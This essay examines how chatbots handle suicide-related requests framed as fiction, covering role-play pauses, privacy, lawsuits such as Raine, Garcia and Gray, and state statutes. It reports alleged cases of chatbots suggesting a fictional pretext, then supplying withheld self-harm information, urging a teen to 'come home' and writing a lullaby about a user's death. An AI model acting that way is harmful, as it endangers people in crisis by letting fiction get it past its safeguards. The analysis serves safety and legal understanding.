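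In a pause, the chatbot stops writing as a character or narrator and speaks to the user directly. This breaks the illusion, which matters most in role-play, and a chatbot that pauses every time a character is sad is likely to lose users. But if the user's character has just said goodbye to the user's real sister, answering in character would be worse. The chatbot can say that it is stepping out of the story for a moment, ask whether the user is thinking about suicide, and offer to return to the story afterwards.

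Some crisis services train ordinary people as "gatekeepers", who ask people about suicidal thoughts, persuade them to accept help and refer them to it. Saltz and Leibowicz report that someone they consulted wondered whether chatbots could do this. That seems more realistic than having chatbots provide therapy. Anthropic considers it an improvement that Claude Mythos 5.1 was more likely than its predecessor to ask users directly about suicidal thoughts, and to distinguish them from urges to self-harm without suicidal intent.

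What the chatbot says after it pauses the fiction also matters. In Anthropic's tests, the same model sometimes implied that self-harm works as a way of coping, or agreed too readily with a user's fears about seeking help, even while it discouraged self-harm and recommended human support. A character in a novel might say either of those things without harm, but during a pause the chatbot is speaking as itself, so the user has good reason to believe it.

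Human review and contacting other people require much stronger evidence, preferably from outside the story. Contacting the police raises separate concerns. When Saltz and Leibowicz wrote, they knew of no company that referred self-harm cases to law enforcement, and OpenAI had said in August 2025 that it did not do so, out of respect for people's privacy. Police visits can be dangerous for minorities at higher risk of police violence, and some people avoid helplines because they fear being hospitalised against their will. A police visit to a novelist who had only written a convincing chapter would be both frightening and unwarranted.

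A chatbot doesn't have to work through the responses in order. If someone says they plan to die tonight, it should pause the fiction at once.

### The same chapter for three people

Suppose all three senders ask for the chapter in which Daniel dies. Each sees a banner and, without yet having to prove anything, gets the scene with the spare key and the marked essays. The scene leaves out the method, and the chatbot asks each sender what Daniel's sister misses most.

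The novelist answers that the sister misses being teased, which improves the next draft. Chapter nine is so bleak that the classifier produces a high score. Nothing outside the story suggests danger, so the chatbot briefly asks how the writing is going. The novelist replies that the deadline is worse than the suicide, a joke in poor taste but not a disclosure. When the novelist asks for the farewell note, the chatbot writes its first line and shows the sister reading the rest. The novelist finishes the note alone, and no reviewer ever reads the book.

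The person using the chapter as a pretext has little interest in the sister. They ask for more realism, then ask a practical question, then repeat it without mentioning Daniel. The chatbot withholds the answer, as it would have anyway. Because of the change, it also pauses, says the questions no longer seem to be about the book, and asks whether the user is thinking of suicide.

Some people would say yes. Others would deny it or close the window, leaving the chatbot few options. If the person had set up Trusted Contact and the reviewers found the conversation serious enough, someone they know might check on them that evening. Otherwise they leave with a helpline number and without method information, at least from this chatbot. That is a modest result, but better than the two most likely alternatives, a full answer or a flat refusal with no question.

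The early messages from the person writing about themselves look just like the novelist's. The person cares about the chapter and answers the question about the sister at length. Then they mention that they too have thirty essays to mark, and that their own sister is the only one who still calls. A few drafts later, they want the note to use her real name.

None of these remarks would justify much alone, but together they justify a pause, even though the person has been truthful throughout. The chatbot could say that Daniel's life has started to sound a lot like theirs and ask whether they have had thoughts like his. If they say yes, it can set the note aside for now, ask whether they are safe at the moment and whether their sister knows any of this, help them text her, and offer the safety plan.

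The chatbot shouldn't drop the story unless the user wants to. Daniel may be the only way they have found of talking about it, and a chatbot that drops him as soon as it learns the truth would give them a reason to regret telling it. Together they could continue the sister's chapters, or write a version in which Daniel answers the phone. If the user says instead that they are fine, the chatbot can return to the chapter, continue to hold off on writing the note, and stay alert to what they say outside the story.

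### Privacy and the fear of being watched

The more of a user's history a system examines, from a single message up to the whole account, the better its evidence of risk and the less privacy the user has. This affects all users, including the great majority who are not at risk. Saltz and Leibowicz note that chatbots generally lack protections equivalent to US health-privacy law, and that users often can't tell how long a company keeps their disclosures or what it uses them for. Novelists who are not at risk also have a professional reason to keep their unpublished drafts private.

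Companies can limit what they pass on. Anthropic sends no conversations or account details to helplines or Koko. OpenAI leaves the conversation out of its message to a trusted contact. Safety summaries contain less than a full transcript and expire, but even a short note that someone was suicidal is highly sensitive.

A more serious objection is that people who know a company is watching for signs of suicide risk will hide them. Saltz and Leibowicz report that many people avoid disclosing suicidal thoughts because they fear involuntary hospitalisation. If writing "I want to die" can lead to a message to a user's mother, some users will stop writing it, and others will attribute the wish to a fictional character.

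If people began hiding their risk from chatbots, it would be particularly bad for a system that has to interpret fiction, because more of the people asking for stories would be at risk and fewer of them would have disclosed it. Companies might respond by monitoring fiction more closely, which would lead people to hide even more. No study seems to have measured the size of this effect.

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that she kept from her therapist, her parents and her best friend, and who later died by suicide. She may have confided in it because she believed that nobody else would find out, in which case more visible monitoring might have kept her from telling the chatbot too. But the privacy that may have allowed her to speak also meant that nobody who loved her knew. A single case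 can't settle which of these concerns should weigh more.

Secret monitoring would avoid deterring people from speaking openly for a while, but it would deceive them about something that matters a great deal to them, and it would stop working once the first few users discovered it. It seems better to monitor openly and make the usual consequences mild. People have little reason to hide if the response is a banner that doesn't affect their account or a question they can ignore. Adults can decide for themselves, when they are calmer, whether they want a friend to be told about a crisis.

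The chatbot also has to be honest about confidentiality. Anthropic lists as an improvement that Claude Mythos 5.1 didn't promise users that crisis lines would never contact emergency services, which they sometimes do. Similarly, if a reviewer might read the conversation, the chatbot shouldn't tell a frightened person that it is just between the two of them, even when Daniel is the one asking.

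## Responsibility when a user gave a fictional reason

When a chatbot accepts a fictional reason and supplies what it should have withheld, and the user later dies by suicide, a court may have to decide who is responsible. The company can argue that the user misled the chatbot, and the family can ask why the chatbot accepted an explanation that anyone could type.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their son Adam died. It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The parents' law firm, Edelson PC, later filed a *First Amended Complaint* containing seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death.

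The parents allege that Adam had been telling ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts since December 2024. They say that in March 2025 ChatGPT itself suggested that his questions might be for a piece of writing and offered to help on that basis, while adding that it was also there for him if his reasons were personal. Adam later gave a fictional reason, and ChatGPT allegedly supplied information it had at first withheld. His parents conclude that ChatGPT taught him how to get round its safeguards, and that it had recognised he might be asking for himself.

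Asking a user about their purpose is often sensible. But if the parents quote the exchange fairly, ChatGPT's question included the answer that would get its help. An open question about what he was working on would not have given him that answer.

The parents also allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April, and ChatGPT's memory had recorded that Adam was 16. They say the company never stopped the conversations its systems were tracking. A novelist's messages could also be flagged hundreds of times, but a novelist would be much less likely to have spent months making disclosures about themselves.

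The parents also say that ChatGPT originally refused outright when users asked about self-harm, until OpenAI instructed it in May 2024 to let users feel heard and never to change the subject or quit the conversation. They believe OpenAI removed a safeguard to keep people engaged. This complaint is harder to accept as it stands, because flat refusals also have drawbacks for people in crisis and for writers. Their objection to what ChatGPT allegedly supplied during the conversation is stronger, since a chatbot can keep talking with someone without answering every question.

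### OpenAI's reply and the state of the case

OpenAI answered in November 2025. According to Claims Journal (2025), the company called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began years before he started using the chatbot, and that people he had asked for help had ignored him.

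Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* reports that OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its rules. These require minors to have parental permission and forbid users to use ChatGPT for self-harm or bypass its safety measures. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way the company had programmed it to act.

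The hundred referrals and the parents' account could both be accurate. The parents themselves describe ChatGPT offering crisis resources and then continuing to help, much like the mixed replies Transluce found in later models. A count of referrals doesn't show what came after them. Excerpts can also mislead. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the original complaint quoted the chats selectively. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family has since chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

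In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped Raine with 11 other cases, according to the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. Murphy also paused all 12 cases until a new judge took over. Several of them concern delusions rather than suicide, so how a user's fictional reason affects responsibility is now one issue in a much larger proceeding.

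Judge Ethan Schulman approved a joint leadership team for the plaintiffs in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December 2026 the number of lawsuits had grown to 33, and the parties were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No trial has yet tested the Raines' allegations or OpenAI's defence that Adam got round its protections.

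### Misuse that a company can foresee

Whether ChatGPT is a product or a service matters because the maker of a defective product can be liable for injuries even if it took reasonable care, whereas someone injured by a service usually has to prove carelessness. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service. The families reply that they are suing over design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety.

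A product's maker must also allow for some misuse. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* lists foreseeable misuse among the design questions that product liability law already covers, alongside warnings, defaults and safeguards. Under California's standard jury instruction, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI pleaded both "misuse" and "unforeseeable use", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*.

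It seems clearly foreseeable that a user would give a fictional reason. People had been using stories to get round chatbots' safeguards since soon after ChatGPT's release in 2022, and according to the parents, ChatGPT itself brought up the writing purpose. OpenAI's rule against bypassing safeguards also suggests that the company expected people to try.

Foreseeable misuse alone doesn't make a product defective, though, just as a kitchen knife isn't defective because someone could use it to cause harm. The parents would still have to show that ChatGPT's design fell short and that this contributed to Adam's death. They could describe a safer design in which the model withholds information about self-harm methods whatever purpose the user gives. OpenAI introduced safe-completion training with GPT-5 in August 2025, after Adam had died. Whether a jury may count that improvement against the company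 could depend on whether ChatGPT counts as a product. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's Supreme Court allowed evidence of later improvements in strict liability cases, although state law excludes it as proof of negligence.

Another weakness of the circumvention defence is that a user can get round a limit with a fictional reason only if the limit has an exception for fiction, which the user didn't create.

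Deception still affects how much blame the deceived party deserves. A locksmith who opens a door for a man claiming to have lost his keys may have done nothing wrong. The locksmith has much less of an excuse if the man had said an hour earlier that the house belonged to his former wife. Similarly, OpenAI's defence is weaker after months of alleged disclosures than it would be if Adam had begun his first conversation by asking for help with a novel.

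California juries can also divide responsibility by percentage, even in product liability cases. If a jury assigned 20% of the fault to a user's deception, the company would owe 20% less in damages. But few jurors may want to assign much blame to a 16-year-old in crisis.

The argument from the terms of use is weaker. OpenAI can use its terms to close an account, but California lets minors cancel most contracts, and its courts have long prevented manufacturers from using contract terms to escape strict liability for injuries. A ban on using ChatGPT for self-harm is also an odd defence, because the people who break it are the ones the safeguards are supposed to protect.

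The fictional reason also does not cover everything the parents allege. They say Adam gave no such reason in his last conversation, and that ChatGPT told him it knew what he was asking. If so, OpenAI would have to defend ChatGPT's replies that night on other grounds, such as causation.

State governments use the weakness of safeguards differently. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, and they point out that some of its guardrails are easy to circumvent. Because the case is about what OpenAI promised, a user getting past a safeguard with a fictional story is evidence for the states.

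### Role-play as the product

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the conversations were already fictional, so the user did not need to invent a fictional reason. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had spent months in role-play with a chatbot that spoke as a character from the television series *Game of Thrones*.

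Garcia alleges that the chatbot asked her son whether he had a plan for suicide, and that in their last exchange he wrote of coming home to the character, which urged him to come. Within the story, coming home meant a reunion, but Garcia alleges that her son meant his death. Character.AI did remind users that everything its characters said was made up, but nobody could tell from that reminder which meaning he had in mind. Because the company had supplied the fictional frame, it could hardly accuse him of using fiction to get around the product's safeguards.

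In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to continue. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas and expression within it. Google could also be liable as a component maker because Garcia alleged that it had contributed technology to the app, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025).

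Role-play makes it hard to separate design from expression. A character's words look like expression and a missing age check looks like design, but a chatbot that stays in character after a user mentions suicide involves both, because its developer trained it to continue a scene and the scene consists of words. The most workable approach may be to ask whether the company could have fixed the problem without knowing the story. For example, it could have made every character pause when a user seemed to be in danger.

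The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury or appeal court will decide these questions in Garcia's case. Conway's ruling came at an early stage and does not bind the California judge hearing Raine.

### A lullaby for one person

*Gray v. OpenAI* is one of the twelve cases that Judge Murphy grouped together. Stephanie Gray is the mother of Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado who died by suicide in autumn 2025. She alleges that ChatGPT rewrote *Goodnight Moon*, Margaret Wise Brown's children's bedtime book, as a lullaby about her son's death, using details from his life.

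If Gray is right about the lullaby, a strict limit on method information would not have prevented it. Gordon didn't need a pretext either, since he wanted the literary text itself. The lullaby raises the same problem as Daniel's farewell note, because in both the danger comes from how well the writing fits a real person.

A suit filed in October 2026 involves philosophical framing instead of fiction. Charbel Habib alleges that ChatGPT took on the role of philosophy mentor to his 15-year-old son Mathias, who died in April 2026, and romanticised the deaths of ancient thinkers. According to Focal News, he also claims that ChatGPT introduced existential ideas unprompted. Like the Raines, the family attributes the framing partly to the chatbot.

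A history of Stoicism has to mention how some Stoics died, and a lullaby about death could comfort a grieving family. To judge either text properly, a court has to consider what information the chatbot had about the reader.

### Songs, television and a manual

US courts have usually rejected suits that blame a published work for a suicide. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), the parents of a 19-year-old who died by suicide after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records sued the singer and his record company. A California appeals court ruled that the First Amendment barred the claim. Speech can lose First Amendment protection if it is intended and likely to incite imminent lawless action, but the court found that Osbourne's lyrics did not meet that test. It also found that Osbourne and CBS could not reasonably have foreseen the death.

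The McCollums had relied on *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), in which California's Supreme Court held a radio station liable after its contest sent teenagers racing across Los Angeles to find a disc jockey. Two of them forced another driver off the road, and he died. The appeal court distinguished the cases partly because the station had urged its listeners on during a live broadcast, while Osbourne had recorded his songs years before and was not addressing anyone in particular.

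The family of a 15-year-old girl sued Netflix over *13 Reasons Why* with a newer argument. They claimed that its recommendation system had steered vulnerable young people towards the series without an adequate warning. A federal judge in California dismissed the suit in 2022, finding that the claims still depended on the content of the programme, because every viewer saw the same episodes even if the recommendations were personalised.

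Courts have given instructions less protection. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeal court allowed relatives of murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The manual reportedly began as a novel, and the publisher had labelled it for academic study only, but the court gave the label little weight. The ruling is narrow because the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of argument, that it intended to help criminals. It still supports the view that an academic or fictional label doesn't change what a reader can do with information about methods.

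### Is chatbot output speech?

Character Technologies relied on the earlier suits over music and television to argue that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output even if that output had contributed to a suicide. According to Futurism, Conway wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". Bloomberg Government's article on the Raine suit said the judge rejected the argument, but its *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reported that she declined to rule on whether the output was speech. The second description is more accurate because she left the question open for a later stage.

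The test for incitement depends on the speaker's intent, and it is unclear whose intent would count when a model writes the words. The developer didn't choose them, and the user only asked for them. But users also have a right to receive speech, so a novelist who wants a bleak chapter has an interest in receiving it whatever a court decides about the model.

A text that a chatbot writes for one person differs from a song in ways that bear on responsibility. Osbourne knew nothing about his listener, while ChatGPT may have months of a user's disclosures. A chatbot can also stop partway to ask how the user is, which a song can't do. If a court makes a record company pay damages over a song, other musicians may avoid the subject, and every listener loses something. Declining to write a lullaby for one man who has said he wants to die doesn't limit what anyone else can read.

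These differences make the chatbot resemble the radio station in *Weirum* more than the singer in *McCollum*. They are smallest in a first message, when the chatbot has no more information about Daniel's author than Osbourne had about his audience. A sensible rule would give wide protection to sad or disturbing fiction and less to text that a chatbot tailors to a user who appears to be in danger. Without this distinction, a company afraid of lawsuits could make its chatbot refuse to write about suicide, and novelists would lose the protection *McCollum* gives to musicians.

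### What statutes require

The plaintiffs in Raine, Garcia and Gray rely mainly on older law, because the three deaths occurred before California's Senate Bill 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. The bill covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs. Character.AI clearly fits this definition, and ChatGPT may too, although OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is a general tool.

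An operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to users without a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a referral to a crisis service when a user expresses any of these. The operator must publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals it made. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

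The law makes no exception for a fictional frame. Read literally, the duty to prevent "suicide content" could cover Daniel's chapter even if it leaves out the method. Courts could avoid that result by reading the duty in light of the law's purpose, which is to protect people from harm, but a cautious company may not wait for a ruling. It is also unclear whether a user who types Daniel's lines is expressing suicidal ideation. An operator that shows crisis resources for both fiction and distress, as Anthropic does, can make the referral without deciding that question. Its annual count of referrals would then include novelists, so it would not show how many users were in danger.

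The law comes closest to addressing fiction in its exemption for video game chatbots. The exemption applies only if the chatbot talks only about the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. For example, a shopkeeper in a fantasy game can be exempt from needing a suicide protocol, but not if players can talk to the shopkeeper about wanting to die.

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal ideation that a user expresses. Washington's House Bill 2225, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires reasonable measures to prevent content that encourages self-harm or describes how to carry it out. That wording suits fiction better than California's because it allows a sad chapter but covers method information in any genre. None of the three laws specifies how a chatbot should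 treat a user who speaks only through a character.

Since January 2026, a separate California law, Assembly Bill 316, has barred developers from escaping liability by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. The law leaves open other defences, including causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people, so a company can still argue that a user deceived its chatbot.
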